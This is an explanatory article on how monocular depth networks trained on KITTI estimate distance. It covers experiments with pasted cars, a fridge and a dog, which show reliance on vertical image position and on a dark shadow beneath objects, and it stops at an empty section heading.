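# How monocular depth networks handle objects missing from their training data

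## Estimating depth from one image, and what a pasted object can test

Monocular depth estimation predicts, from a single image, the distance from the camera to whatever appears at each pixel. The output is a depth map, which stores for each pixel either a distance or a disparity, a quantity proportional to inverse distance that is large for near points and zero at infinity. Robotics, automated driving, augmented reality and photo editing use these maps, since one ordinary camera costs less than a stereo rig or a laser scanner. Neural networks have performed the task since 2014, with shrinking errors, but how they do it is less clear. In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* (2019), van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge into a street scene, and a widely used network predicted flat road where the fridge stood. Such a network might have learned geometry, the look of particular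 objects, or only the regularities of its dataset, and ordinary accuracy scores do not show which.

### Why one image does not fix depth

In a pinhole camera with focal length f, measured in pixels, an object of height H at distance Z produces an image fH/Z pixels tall. Multiplying H and Z by the same number leaves this height unchanged, so a car 1.5 m tall at 10 m and a 15 cm model of it at 1 m have the same outline, provided that the model hangs in the air at the right level. If the whole street and the camera's height above it shrink by the same factor as the car, every pixel stays the same. Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus (2014), in *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network*, gave a normal room and a dollhouse as the extreme case. They noted that infinitely many scenes fit any one image, but most are physically implausible, so depth may still be predictable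 with considerable accuracy.

The depth estimate then depends on which scenes are plausible. A network can learn regularities from data, such as that toy cars do not usually float in front of windscreens. People can learn to use similar cues. *Embodied Spatial Intelligence* (2025) notes that those who lose the sight of one eye often regain near-field depth perception by learning to use perspective, occlusion and motion. A still image offers only the first two.

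The output format adds another ambiguity, because a depth map stores only one depth per pixel. When a camera faces a window, the pane and the room behind it lie on the same ray, so both depths are valid. *One Scene, Two Depths* (2026) measured which surface's depth leading networks output in such scenes and found that the networks differ. Even a network that recovered the geometry perfectly would need a convention for which depth to output.

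### KITTI and three kinds of training

Much of the evidence comes from networks trained on KITTI, a dataset of German street scenes that Geiger, Lenz and colleagues describe in *Vision meets Robotics*. They recorded it from a VW station wagon in and around Karlsruhe, in daytime, on five dates in September and October 2011. The car carried a rotating laser scanner and two stereo pairs of cameras, all mounted 1.65 m above the road, with about 54 cm between the two cameras of a pair. The team did not change the sensor setup between recordings, so every KITTI image comes from one height and points in nearly the same direction relative to the road. The labels for moving objects cover cars, vans, trucks, pedestrians, seated people, cyclists and trams, with a remainder class for objects such as trailers and Segways, so most of the obstacles belong to a handful of kinds.

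The most direct way to train a network is on measured depth. The network predicts a distance for each pixel, and an optimiser adjusts its weights to reduce the difference from the laser reading. Eigen and colleagues did this with about 20,000 KITTI images, using one network for the coarse layout of the scene and another to refine it locally. Laser readings are sparse, so they computed the error only at pixels that had one. They also compared logarithms of depth, with a term that partly forgives an error common to the whole image, because overall scale is what a single view leaves most uncertain. Among their measures of accuracy was the one now in general use, the mean absolute relative error:

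Abs Rel = (1/N) Σ |Zᵢ − Zᵢ*| / Zᵢ*

Here Zᵢ is the predicted depth at pixel i, Zᵢ* is the true depth, and N is the number of pixels with a true depth. Lower scores are better. Their network scored 0.190 on KITTI. The average of the training depth maps, returned unchanged for every test image, scored 0.412, which means it was off by about 41% on average. This average is a crude scene prior (an expectation about how scenes are laid out, learned from training images and applied to new ones), and it provides a fair share of the accuracy without using the input image.

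Depth networks can also learn from stereo pairs, without laser measurements. Godard, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2016), in *Unsupervised Monocular Depth Estimation with Left-Right Consistency*, trained MonoDepth, the network that missed the fridge, on 29,000 KITTI images with their stereo partners. The network receives only the left image and predicts how far each pixel shifts sideways between the two views. Training uses these shifts to rebuild each view from the other and penalises any mismatch with the real photograph. Two further terms favour smoothly varying shifts and agreement between the left-to-right and right-to-left shifts. A shift of d pixels converts to depth through Z = bf/d, where b is the distance between the cameras and f is the focal length. With b = 0.54 m and f = 721 px, a point at 10 m shifts by 39 pixels and a point at 30 m by 13. MonoDepth reached an Abs Rel of 0.124 on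 KITTI's own 200 evaluation images and 0.148 on the test images chosen by Eigen and colleagues. Video can replace the second camera. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, describe how Zhou and colleagues added a network that estimates the camera's movement between frames, and rebuilt one frame from another. A single moving camera does not reveal absolute scale, so researchers commonly scale each predicted map so that its median matches the true median, as *Cascade Network for Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2020) does after training on 39,810 triplets of KITTI frames. Neither procedure uses object labels, and a correct shift lowers the loss however the network arrived at it.

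Depth foundation models, the large networks meant to work on any image, learn from many datasets at once. These datasets do not share a unit. Some give depth in metres, measured by laser, some give depth of unknown scale, and some give only disparities. The common remedy, which Liu and colleagues trace to the MiDaS models, is to find the scale s and shift t that minimise |s·Z + t − Z*| before computing the training error. A network trained this way predicts relative depth, which ranks points from near to far but does not give their distance in metres. Metric models such as Depth Pro do give metres, and also estimate the focal length. Foundation models also use far more data than earlier networks. Depth Anything used 1.5 million labelled images and 62 million unlabelled ones, for which an ensemble of models supplied the depth. The teacher network for its successor, Depth Anything V2, was trained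 only on synthetic images. Both build on DINOv2, an image encoder that learned without labels. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) found families of depth-related features in DINO that respond to converging perspective lines, the soft gradients of shadows, and abrupt changes of texture. In a uniform comparison on KITTI by Liu and colleagues, Depth Pro has an Abs Rel of 0.068 and MoGe-2, another recent model, has 0.048. Both figures were computed after fitting scale and shift to the true depth, whereas MonoDepth's 0.124 was computed without that fit, so the gap somewhat overstates the progress.

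### Two cues on a flat road

Van Dijk and de Croon list eight cues from research on human vision that a network could use to estimate depth: position in the image, occlusion, texture density, linear perspective, apparent size, shading, focus blur, and the bluish haze of great distances. They expected only position and apparent size to matter for obstacles in KITTI. The images are too coarse for texture density or blur to help, and the distances are too short for haze. Occlusion shows which of two objects is closer, but not how far away either is. They considered linear perspective and shading less relevant to obstacles.

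Apparent size follows from the pinhole relation above. If an object of true height H is h pixels tall in the image, then

Z = fH/h

The formula requires H, which no image contains, but this is a smaller problem for common road users. *WeakM3D* (2022) reports that KITTI's cars are mainly 1.5 to 1.7 m wide, while their distances run from 0 to 80 m, so a network that identified a car and used a typical size would seldom be far wrong. Any error in H causes a proportional error in distance. *GUPNet++* (2023), a 3D object detector, misestimates the height of KITTI objects by 8.3 cm on average. For a car 1.5 m tall, that is an error of 5.5%, or about 1.7 m of distance when the car is 30 m away.

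Vertical image position requires no object size at all. Suppose that the camera stands at height Y above a flat road and points horizontally. The place where an object touches the road, its ground contact point, lies Y below the camera and Z in front of it, so it appears fY/Z pixels below the centre of the image. As Z grows this offset shrinks to zero, and the row it approaches is the horizon. Tilt the camera slightly and all the rows shift together, horizon included. If y is the row of the contact point and y_h that of the horizon, both counted downwards from the image centre, then y − y_h = fY/Z, and

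Z = fY/(y − y_h)

*GVDepth* (Koledić, Petrović and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact formula for a camera pitched by an angle θ, which in the same notation is Z = fY/(y cos θ − f sin θ). For small θ, cos θ is almost 1 and f sin θ is almost fθ, which is the horizon row, so the exact formula approximately reduces to the simpler one. The simpler formula assumes a flat road, a known camera height and tilt, and an object that rests on the ground. The last assumption excludes the floating model car.

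KITTI-like values give a numerical example of the two cues. The camera height is 1.65 m, and a focal length of about 721 px is typical of the rectified images. That is close to the 696 px implied by the specifications in *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun), which list a sensor 1392 px wide with a 90-degree opening angle. For the height of a car, 1.5 m is a reasonable round figure, since *Monocular 3D Object Detection with Decoupled Structured Polygon Estimation* (2020) uses an average of 1.46 m and *Camera Height Doesn't Change* (2023) compares its own estimates with a fixed 1.59 m.

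| Distance to car | Height in the image (fH/Z) | Contact point below horizon (fY/Z) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 108 px | 119 px |
| 20 m | 54 px | 59 px |
| 30 m | 36 px | 40 px |

Both columns shrink with distance, but their ratio stays at H/Y, here 1.5/1.65, or 0.91. The two cues therefore agree in an unaltered photograph of a car on a flat road, so a network that used only one of them could score as well as a network that used only the other.

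The cues fail differently, though. According to Koledić and colleagues, vertical position carries over well from one environment to another because it depends less on what the object is, but it is very sensitive to calibration errors and becomes less accurate as depth increases. If the car's nose dips or rises by 0.4 degrees, the horizon moves by 5 pixels. If the network keeps using the old horizon, an obstacle 10 m away comes out at 9.6 or 10.4 m, and one 30 m away comes out at 27 or 34 m.

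Both formulas contain f and one contains Y, but a network trained with a single camera can learn these values as constants instead of inferring them from the image. MonoDepth showed an early sign of this dependence. When trained only on Cityscapes, another dataset of German street scenes, it scored 0.699 on KITTI instead of 0.124, which Godard and colleagues attributed to the difference in camera calibration. This result does not show which cue the network used, because changing the focal length distorts depth estimates from either one.

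### Three hypotheses and what they predict

Separating the cues requires an image in which they imply different depths. The pasted-object test creates one by inserting a cut-out object into a photograph, then measures how the depth map changes. Shrinking the car at 10 m from 108 to 54 pixels, while leaving its wheels 119 pixels below the horizon, changes the size formula's estimate to 20 m but leaves the position formula's at 10 m. A predicted depth near 15 m would suggest that the network mixes the two cues.

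The same method can add a novel object, one of a kind that does not appear in the training data. Abs Rel barely reflects depth errors on such an object, and does not reflect them at all if the test set contains no objects of that kind. For example, a fridge 0.6 m wide and 1.8 m tall, 10 m away, covers about 43 by 130 pixels, or 1.2% of a 1242 by 375 KITTI image. If the depth map were wrong by 100% over the entire fridge and unchanged elsewhere, Abs Rel for that image would rise by only 0.012.

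Three hypotheses cover most of what a network might have learned. Under hypothesis A, it recognises familiar classes and applies a typical size for each. Under hypothesis B, it applies ground-plane geometry to anything that stands on the road. Under hypothesis C, it applies that geometry only where it finds features that accompanied obstacles in training. Such a feature is a shortcut because it predicts the right answer in the training data but is not the reason the answer is right. The dark strip of shadow under a car is an obvious candidate, since nearly every car in KITTI has one but an object without a shadow can also be an obstacle.

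C is more than a variant of B because the position formula turns a contact point into a distance but does not locate the contact point. Van Dijk and de Croon observe that a network has to find where an object meets the ground and also find its outline, to fill the right region of the depth map. A network could have the geometry exactly right and still fail at either task.

| Pasted object | A: typical size of a known class | B: ground geometry for anything | C: ground geometry where a learned feature is present |
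|---|---|---|---|
| Car at half size, wheels left in place | Distance doubles | Distance unchanged | Distance unchanged |
| Fridge without a shadow | No size to apply: missing, or at a wrong distance | Appears at the distance of its base | Missing, with road in its place |
| Fridge with a shadow | Same as without the shadow | Same as without the shadow | Appears at the distance of its base |
| Black triangle | No size to apply: missing, or at a wrong distance | Appears at the distance of its lowest point | Appears if a dark lower edge is enough; missing if the feature is car texture or car shape |

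The column for C assumes that the feature is a dark region at the base. If the feature were left unspecified, C could explain any missed object by saying that it lacked the feature. The shrunken car separates A from the other two hypotheses but does not separate B from C, because a small car still has its shadow and wheels. The two fridges are a better test of B against C, since they differ only in the shadow. The triangle is harder to interpret. The first version of van Dijk and de Croon's paper describes two, one filled with car texture and one uniformly black, and a flat black triangle on a road could be a patch of fresh tar. Ground-plane geometry gives the same distance to the triangle's lowest point whether it is upright or flat, so it cannot distinguish the two.

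A pasted fridge differs from a real one in ways unrelated to its novelty. It has hard cut edges, may be lit from the wrong side, and casts no shadow unless someone paints one. The natural control is a car pasted in the same way, with its size and position indicating the same distance. If the network places the car correctly but misses the fridge, cut edges and odd lighting alone are unlikely to explain the failure. The missing shadow still could, if the car was cut out with its own shadow.

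## Cars pasted at the wrong size or height in the image

Van Dijk and de Croon pasted cars into street scenes and changed their size and vertical position separately to test which of the two cues the networks use. Cars are the most familiar obstacles in KITTI, so if a network misjudges a car's distance, the cause is not that the object is new to it.

### Making the cues disagree

The cut-outs, mostly cars, came from KITTI's scene flow images. Van Dijk and de Croon labelled each one with its position in the original image and its position relative to the camera, such as one lane to the left and facing the camera. They also labelled the places in each test image where a car could go, such as an empty left lane. They could then paste a car photographed in the left lane into a left lane, where its viewing angle still looked right.

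They did not measure the true distance to the cut-outs, so they worked with relative distances. A car at its original size and position has a relative distance of 1.0, and they increased this value in steps of 0.1 up to 3.0. If Z is the original distance and Z′ the new one, the car's scale s and its new ground contact point (x′, y′) are

s = Z/Z′

x′ = x · Z/Z′

y′ = y_h + (y − y_h) · Z/Z′

Here x and y are the old coordinates of the contact point, measured from the centre of the image, and y_h is the horizon row. At twice the distance, the car is half as large and its contact point lies half as far below the horizon, as the two cue formulas require. Van Dijk and de Croon used a single horizon row for the whole dataset, but the true row varies by up to about 10 pixels either way, which adds some scatter whenever the car is moved.

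The experiment used three sets of images. In the control set, the car's size and position both changed with distance, as they would for a real car. In the second set only the size changed, and in the third only the position. The table applies the rule to a car 1.5 m tall that starts 10 m away, using the KITTI-like focal length of 721 px and camera height of 1.65 m. Every row after the first has a relative distance of 3.0.

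| What changed | Height in the image | Contact point below horizon | Distance implied by size | Distance implied by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 108 px | 119 px | 10 m | 10 m |
| Size and position | 36 px | 40 px | 30 m | 30 m |
| Position only | 108 px | 40 px | 10 m | 30 m |
| Size only | 36 px | 119 px | 30 m | 10 m |

If position gives the right distance, the car that only moved would be 4.5 m tall and the car that only shrank would be half a metre tall. No car in KITTI is close to either height, so even a modest influence of size should be visible in the depth map.

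Van Dijk and de Croon measured a car's estimated distance by averaging the depth map over a flat patch around the lights on its front or rear. An average over the whole car would have included its side, which recedes from the camera. A network might infer a car's length from its apparent size but its distance from another cue. Shrinking the car would then change the average depth only by changing the estimated length, and the experiment would wrongly suggest that the network uses apparent size to estimate distance.

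They tested four published networks. MonoDepth learned from stereo pairs, while SfMLearner (by Zhou and colleagues) and LKVOLearner (by Wang and colleagues) learned from video. Semodepth (by Kuznietsov and colleagues) is semi-supervised and learned from both laser depth and stereo pairs.

### The networks follow position

In the control set, MonoDepth, SfMLearner and Semodepth estimated distances close to the correct ones, so the pasting itself did not disrupt them. LKVOLearner overestimated the distance even here, which makes its overestimates elsewhere hard to interpret.

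When only the car's position changed, all four networks still estimated its distance roughly correctly. MonoDepth, SfMLearner and LKVOLearner put the car slightly too far away, and Semodepth put it slightly too near. MonoDepth's estimates, the only ones for which the paper reports a spread (N = 1862), were also more scattered than in the control set. When only the car's size changed, none of the networks' distance estimates changed. Even when the car was shrunk to a third of its height, its estimated distance still matched the position of its wheels in the image.

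This is strong evidence against the idea that the networks compute distance from the typical size of a car. It also counts against a simple average of the size and position cues. An average that gave size any weight would have changed when size alone changed, and it would have placed the oversized cars too near, because cars that look large are usually close. Semodepth did place them too near, but MonoDepth and SfMLearner placed them too far away. Size has some effect, since the estimates become less precise without the normal relation between size and position, but it does not seem to supply a second estimate of distance. Van Dijk and de Croon note the change in behaviour but do not explain it.

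Van Dijk and de Croon take the agreement among four networks as a sign that the preference does not depend strongly on architecture or training method. But all four were trained on KITTI, which has a single camera height, so the dataset could still be responsible. The researchers name this lack of variation as one likely cause. The other is that convolutional networks respond to a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the image, but not at every size. The experiment does not show which of the two is responsible.

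Later work found a similar but less one-sided preference for position over size in vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked eleven such models which of two objects was closer, using rendered scenes that varied size and position independently of depth. Misleading position reduced accuracy more than misleading size in eight of the eleven models, but size clearly mattered too, unlike in the four KITTI networks. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, answered correctly 94.4% of the time when both cues agreed with the true depth, 50.2% when size was misleading and 42.8% when position was misleading.

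Zou and Marttinen also measured how well each cue indicates which of two objects is closer in real indoor photographs. The lower of two objects at clearly different heights in the image was closer in 76.3% of cases, while the larger of two objects with clearly different apparent sizes was closer in only 58.1%. Position may therefore have more influence because it is the better guide, though Zou and Marttinen do not claim to have shown this. The explanation fits KITTI less well, because its cars vary so little in real size that apparent size is a good guide there too.

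Accuracy scores can hide a preference for judging higher objects as farther away. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) sorted the depth questions in two benchmarks by whether the farther object was also higher in the image. It was higher in 80.9% of the questions in one benchmark and 60.5% in the other, and clearly lower in only about 11% of each. Fine-tuning on more spatial data did not reliably help. After training on two million extra examples, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 60.9% on the first benchmark's questions where the farther object was higher and 24.0% on those where it was lower, a wider gap than before.

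Zou and Marttinen tested Qwen3-VL-8B on rendered scenes where position was a misleading depth cue. A linear readout of the model's internal representations of the two objects gave the correct depth order 99.0% of the time, but the model's answers were right only 42.8% of the time. A model's outputs can therefore be wrong even when its internal representations contain the right information. So the pasted cars show which cue determines the depth map, but they don't show that the networks have no information about size.

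### A horizon that moves only part of the way

An object's vertical position in the image indicates its distance only when measured relative to the horizon. A network could locate the horizon in each image, for instance from the point where the edges of the road converge, or it could use the same row for every image. On KITTI, a fixed row would work fairly well because the horizon moves only when the car pitches or bounces or the road slopes.

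Van Dijk and de Croon read the horizon off the depth map itself. On a flat road, the formulas for stereo disparity and vertical position together give

disparity = (b/Y)(y − y_h)

where b is the distance between the stereo cameras and Y the camera's height. Disparity thus increases in a straight line down the image, starting from zero at the horizon. They took a central region of road from each depth map and fitted a line to it with RANSAC, a procedure that ignores outlying points. Extending the line to zero disparity gave the horizon that the depth map implied, and they compared this with the true horizon from KITTI's laser data.

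In this comparison, a network that tracked the horizon perfectly would produce a slope of 1, and a network with a fixed horizon would produce a slope of 0. Van Dijk and de Croon expected one of these two results. MonoDepth's slope was 0.60, with a correlation of 0.50 over 1,892 unmodified images. The slope and correlation are somewhat uncertain, because the true horizon varied by only about 10 pixels in either direction and any error in the laser-based values would lower the slope.

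Van Dijk and de Croon therefore ran a second experiment with larger shifts of known size. From each of 194 images, they cut seven crops of 993 by 300 pixels, at heights from 30 pixels above the centre to 30 pixels below it, to imitate a change in camera pitch of 2 to 3 degrees. They compared the horizon in each depth map with the horizon for the central crop, so that any constant error cancelled out. All four networks responded to the shift but underestimated it. For MonoDepth, their preprint reports a slope of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.92, much stronger than in the first experiment.

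The predicted disparities of cars and other obstacles also changed as the crop moved, even though cropping leaves an obstacle the same number of pixels below the horizon. Van Dijk and de Croon conclude that the networks use the vertical image position of objects rather than their distance to the horizon. This conclusion is too strong for MonoDepth if the network handles obstacles as it handles the road. MonoDepth moved the road by 71% of the shift, whereas a network that used only image position would not have moved it at all (a slope of 0).

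A calculation gives an idea of what the missing 29% could do. It is an illustration, not a measurement, and assumes that obstacles go wrong by the same share as the road. Of a 30-pixel shift, 8.7 pixels remain uncorrected. With the KITTI-like values used above, an object 20 m away touches the road 59.5 pixels below the horizon. If the uncorrected part moves it down, the distance comes out as

721 × 1.65 / (59.5 + 8.7) ≈ 17 m

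and if it moves the object up, as about 23 m. With no correction at all, the results would be 13 m and 40 m. For the 10-pixel shifts that occur in ordinary KITTI images, the same 29% costs only about 1 m at this distance, so normal test scores would hardly reveal the problem. On the road the direction of the error matters as well. When a car brakes, its nose dips and everything in the image moves up, so an obstacle ahead would come out farther away than it is.

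Camera roll, a sideways tilt, causes a similar difficulty. With a roll of 5 degrees, two contact points at the same distance, 300 pixels to the left and right of the image centre, appear about 52 pixels apart in height. A network that estimates distance from image rows has to allow for this. Van Dijk and de Croon imitated roll by cutting out crops tilted by up to 10 degrees in either direction. They then measured the road's angle in the depth map from pixels in a narrow band of disparity, which form a horizontal line when the road is level. All four networks again detected the tilt but underestimated it.

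Other experiments suggest that networks learn a typical camera angle from their training images. In *Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation of Untextured Indoor Rotated Scenes* (2021), the errors of a network trained only on level images grew with the pitch of the test images. Two networks whose training images included pitch had nearly constant error over the same range. Training on varied pitch can evidently teach a network to compensate, at least in that study's indoor scenes.

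Training on large collections of photographs has not removed the problem, although DPT, a network trained on many datasets, handles tilt better than MonoDepth. In *Breaking the Horizontal Prior*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) rotated test images from five datasets, including KITTI. The error (Abs Rel) of Depth Anything V2 was 0.096 on level images, 0.109 with rolls of up to 15 degrees and 0.127 with rolls of up to 90 degrees. Tang and colleagues attribute this to photographers usually keeping the camera level, and they found that most images in a sample of 20,000 were close to level. Training a baseline network on randomly rotated images only partly supported this explanation, as it lowered the error for rolls of up to 90 degrees from 0.135 to 0.119 but raised the error on level images from 0.100 to 0.104. *Sphere-Depth* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 360-degree images, with errors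 lowest when the camera is nearly level and higher towards 40 degrees of pitch or roll. These errors are averaged over whole images, so they do not show how far the estimated position of any single obstacle shifts.

### How people use the same cues

People also judge distance from how far an object lies below eye level. Ooi, Wu and He (2001), in *Distance determined by the angular declination below the horizon*, tested this with prism goggles that changed the angle at which volunteers saw objects. According to Science News, the wearers judged objects to be closer than they were, and nearly always missed when they walked blindfolded towards a target or threw beanbags at it. *Direct manipulation of perceived angular declination affects perceived size and distance* confirmed the effect with an optical method that changed the perceived angle without relying on adaptation to prisms.

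Eye level in these experiments is where a person expects the horizon to be, which may differ from where it is visible. In this respect people resemble a network with a partly fixed horizon, but they can correct their expectation quickly, while a trained network can't adjust without further training. Volunteers who first walked around a lighted room in the goggles tended to judge distances correctly, and made the opposite error for a while after taking them off.

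Size influences people more than it influenced the four networks. Sousa, Brenner and Smeets (2011) showed people virtual cubes in complete darkness and asked how far away the cubes were. Most people judged smaller cubes to be farther away, although they did not know the cubes' true sizes. They relied on image size twice as strongly when the cubes varied only slightly in size. The cars in KITTI also vary little in size, so a person who had learned from the same images would have good reason to use size. *Familiar size affects the perceived size and distance of real objects* found that known size influences perceived distance even when people look at real objects with both eyes.

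People also seem to make better use of the horizon in a picture. The review *Influence of Multi-Cue Interaction on Human Depth Perception in Three-Dimensional Space* reports that when experimenters separate an object's height in the picture from its distance to the horizon, the distance to the horizon usually predicts more reliably how people order objects by depth. In *The influence of eye level and the horizon*, Kim and Harris (2026) showed 14 people a corridor for one second and asked them to mark its horizon. The true horizon lay at −0.073, 0 or 0.073 on a scale from −0.5 at the bottom of the screen to 0.5 at the top, and the average marks were at −0.073, −0.012 and 0.058. Between the lowest and highest horizons, the marks moved by about 90% of the true shift, compared with 71% for MonoDepth. The comparison is only rough, because a corridor's converging walls make the horizon easy to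 find and people marked it directly.

However, people's judgements are not accurate enough to serve as a standard. Kim and Harris (2022), in *Can People Infer Distance in a 2D Scene*, asked people to adjust the size or position of a picture of their own smartphone in an outdoor scene on a screen. They mostly put the phones in the right order of distance up to about 12 m, but the sizes they chose were inconsistent with the positions they chose. The later study used a cereal box in a life-size projected corridor. People positioned the box accurately when given its size, but made it too large when given its position.

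People and depth networks do not make the same errors just because they use the same cue. In *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, Kubota and Fukiage (2025) collected people's distance judgements at 16 points in each of 652 KITTI scenes and compared them with the output of 69 depth models. They removed the part of each estimate that true depth explained and correlated what remained. The correlation between different groups of people was 0.94. Most models also correlated positively with people, but much less strongly, and the most accurate models were not the most human-like.

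### Near at the bottom, far at the top

Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, found independent evidence that vertical position in the image itself affects predicted depth. They used adversarial perturbations to change the scenes that depth networks predicted. For street scenes, a vertical flip was much harder to produce than a change of scale, and harder than a horizontal flip. They also gave a network upside-down photographs. It still predicted near depths in the bottom half of the image, where the sky now was, and far depths in the top half, which contained the road and the cars. An indoor network did not have this bias, so it probably came from the outdoor training images.

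Unlike the images with pasted cars, the upside-down photographs have sky in their lower half, so there is no road for an object to touch and ground-plane geometry gives no reason to predict anything near. The near depths predicted there seem to come from a scene prior tied to the rows of the image. Such a prior would also explain why the predicted horizon moves less than the true one when the camera tilts.

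Hypothesis A (a typical size for each familiar class) fails for cars, because shrinking a car did not change its estimated distance at all. Hypotheses B (ground-plane geometry for any object) and C (the same geometry, but only where a learned feature is present) both remain possible, though the geometry includes a partly assumed camera angle.

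## The fridge and the dog that the network did not see

A network that estimates distance from the place where an object meets the road should be able to do so for any kind of object, because the position formula doesn't depend on what the object is. Van Dijk and de Croon tested this with MonoDepth by pasting a fridge and a dog into KITTI street scenes, along with a car for comparison. The car appeared in the depth map as an obstacle, but the map showed only flat road where the fridge and the dog stood. In *How deep neural networks see distances in a single image*, a TU Delft news item about the research, de Croon recalls being surprised that the network missed "a large white fridge".

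### What a missed object looks like in the depth map

A depth map has no blank pixels, so a missed object still receives distances. They are roughly those of the road that would be visible if the object were not there. Take a point on the object at height h above the road and at distance Z from the camera. With the camera at height Y, this point lies f(Y − h)/Z pixels below the horizon, and the road that would appear in the same row is at

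Z_road = Z · Y/(Y − h)

At the foot of the object, h is zero and the distance is correct. Further up, the error grows quickly. With KITTI's camera height of 1.65 m, the middle of a 1.8 m fridge standing 10 m away comes out at 22 m, and a point 1.3 m above the ground at 47 m. A program that planned a route from this depth map would treat the fridge's location as open road.

The network has to find an object's ground contact point and its outline, and it can get either one wrong independently. A misjudged contact point would put a fridge-shaped patch at the wrong distance in the depth map, and an incomplete outline would make the fridge the wrong size. MonoDepth produced no patch at all, which suggests that some feature it needs to treat a region as an obstacle was missing. Van Dijk and de Croon set out to find that feature.

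### Colour, texture and shape

The fridge and the dog differ from cars in colour, texture and shape. Van Dijk and de Croon tested the effects of colour and texture by altering KITTI's test images in four ways. They converted one set to greyscale. They gave a second set false colours by keeping each pixel's brightness but taking its hue and saturation from KITTI's label images, which show each class of object in one arbitrary flat colour. The third set was the label images themselves. In the fourth, every object had the average colour of its class, which kept the colours realistic but removed the texture.

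| Test images | Abs Rel | Depths within a factor of 1.25 of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.124 | 84.1% |
| Greyscale | 0.130 | 83.1% |
| False colours, true brightness | 0.128 | 81.6% |
| Label images (flat, arbitrary colours) | 0.192 | 71.4% |
| Flat, class-average colours | 0.244 | 69.1% |

Removing or falsifying the colours hardly changed the error, while removing the texture raised it by 55% in one set and 97% in the other. The tolerance for wrong colours is not surprising, because the network could not rely on exact colours during training. Godard and colleagues gave each image a 50% chance of having its brightness changed by a factor between 0.5 and 2 and each colour channel by up to 20%.

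The network also did better on the label images than on the class-average images, although the label images look less like a street. Van Dijk and de Croon take this as a sign that contrast between neighbouring regions, or between bright and dark parts of an object, matters more than the right colour. This seems plausible because the average colours of roads, pavements and buildings are probably similar greys, whereas the label colours differ strongly.

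These scores are only indirect evidence about obstacles, however, because they cover whole images. Missing a fridge in every image would raise Abs Rel by about 0.012, twice the rise that greyscale caused, so a network that missed a few small obstacles in greyscale could have produced the same small rise. Painting the whole road in one colour also erases the shadows on it, so the larger errors on the flat-colour images may come partly from missing shadows instead of missing texture.

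In the tests of shape, which also used pasted objects, MonoDepth detected two triangles, one filled with a car's texture and one plain black, and placed each at the distance of its lowest point. Detection therefore requires neither a familiar shape nor a familiar texture. The network cannot have missed the fridge just because it does not look like a car, since a black triangle looks even less like one.

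Van Dijk and de Croon then removed parts of a pasted car until the network no longer detected it. Removing the interior made no significant difference, because the network filled in the missing middle. Even when only the bottom and side edges were left, the depth map was almost the same as for the complete car. When they removed just the bottom edge, the depth map showed two thin upright objects, one at each side of the car.

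MonoDepth's training offers a possible reason for the filling-in, though van Dijk and de Croon did not test it. One of the terms that Godard and colleagues minimised during training is

C = (1/N) Σ ( |∂ₓd| e^(−|∂ₓI|) + |∂ᵧd| e^(−|∂ᵧI|) )

where d is the disparity, I is the image, N is the number of pixels, and ∂ₓ and ∂ᵧ are the changes from one pixel to the next, sideways and downwards. Every change in disparity adds to the penalty, but a change that coincides with an edge in the image adds less. The cheapest depth maps are therefore even within a region and jump at visible edges. A network trained in this way has good reason to extend the depth of an outline across whatever lies inside it.

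The bottom edge matters more than the top one. *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, a blog post that repeats these experiments, reports that MonoDepth failed to detect the top part of a car when it was only a thin horizontal strip. The post relates this to a known problem with side-by-side stereo cameras, the kind that produced MonoDepth's training images. A horizontal line looks nearly the same after a sideways shift, so comparing the two views reveals little about its distance.

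### A dark region, not just a strong edge

The fridge and the dog both appeared in the depth map once Van Dijk and de Croon painted a black shadow along the bottom of each. The fridge appeared only up to the line between its two doors. The network had detected the fridge's ground contact point but only part of its outline, and seems to have treated the gap between the doors as its top edge.

A black shadow adds both a strong edge and a dark region where the object meets the road. In their May 2019 preprint, van Dijk and de Croon favoured the edge as the explanation and concluded that the network needs a strong one at the ground contact point. De Croon gave TU Delft the same explanation, that the pasted fridge had too little contrast with the road, and the proposed remedy was to include low-contrast conditions in the training set.

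In the version they published later that year, Van Dijk and de Croon added an experiment that separates the two explanations. They pasted a shape into 60 background images, at places where it did not overlap any cars, and varied the brightness and thickness of its bottom edge. Brightness ranged from 0 (black) to 1 (white) in steps of 0.1, and thickness from 0 to 15 pixels. For comparison, they also used completely filled shapes and shapes with a realistic texture. They then measured how far the network's distance estimates were from its estimate for the realistic, filled shape. A small error therefore means that the altered shape produced a similar estimate, not necessarily that the estimate was close to the true distance.

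A completely black edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the mean error below 10%. A white edge did not lead to detection at any thickness, although its contrast with the road was similar, so contrast alone does not seem to be enough. A black edge even gave a smaller error than an edge with realistic texture, so the network evidently does not need anything recognisable as the underside of a car. Van Dijk and de Croon conclude that the network responds mainly to darkness, and they write on their conference poster that detection "seems to be triggered by the shadow underneath the object".

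The later explanation also fits the fridge better. A white fridge on grey asphalt does not obviously lack contrast, but its lower edge is bright where a car's is dark. Which explanation is right affects what training data to add. More images in fog or dim light might help if the problem were weak contrast. But if the problem is a missing dark region, the training set needs obstacles that are pale at the bottom or cast no visible shadow, and these could be photographed in clear weather.

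The experiment does not show whether a "dark" edge has to be black or only darker than the road around it. The second seems more likely, because training randomly halved or doubled the brightness of images. No fixed level of grey could then reliably indicate a shadow, but a shadow was still darker than its surroundings.

The required thickness also makes sense for cars. If the 13 pixels refer to a full-size KITTI image, with a focal length of about 721 pixels, they correspond to 18 cm at a distance of 10 m. This is close to the gap between an ordinary car and the road. Thin dark lines on a road are more often cracks, seams or the shadows of cables, so a network would usually be right to ignore them.

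Completely filled shapes gave the best distance estimates. Van Dijk and de Croon suspect that filling a shape hides background edges that the network might otherwise mistake for part of the outline. This would be the same kind of mistake it made with the fridge's doors, where it took an irrelevant line for the end of the object.

### Why training would favour the shadow

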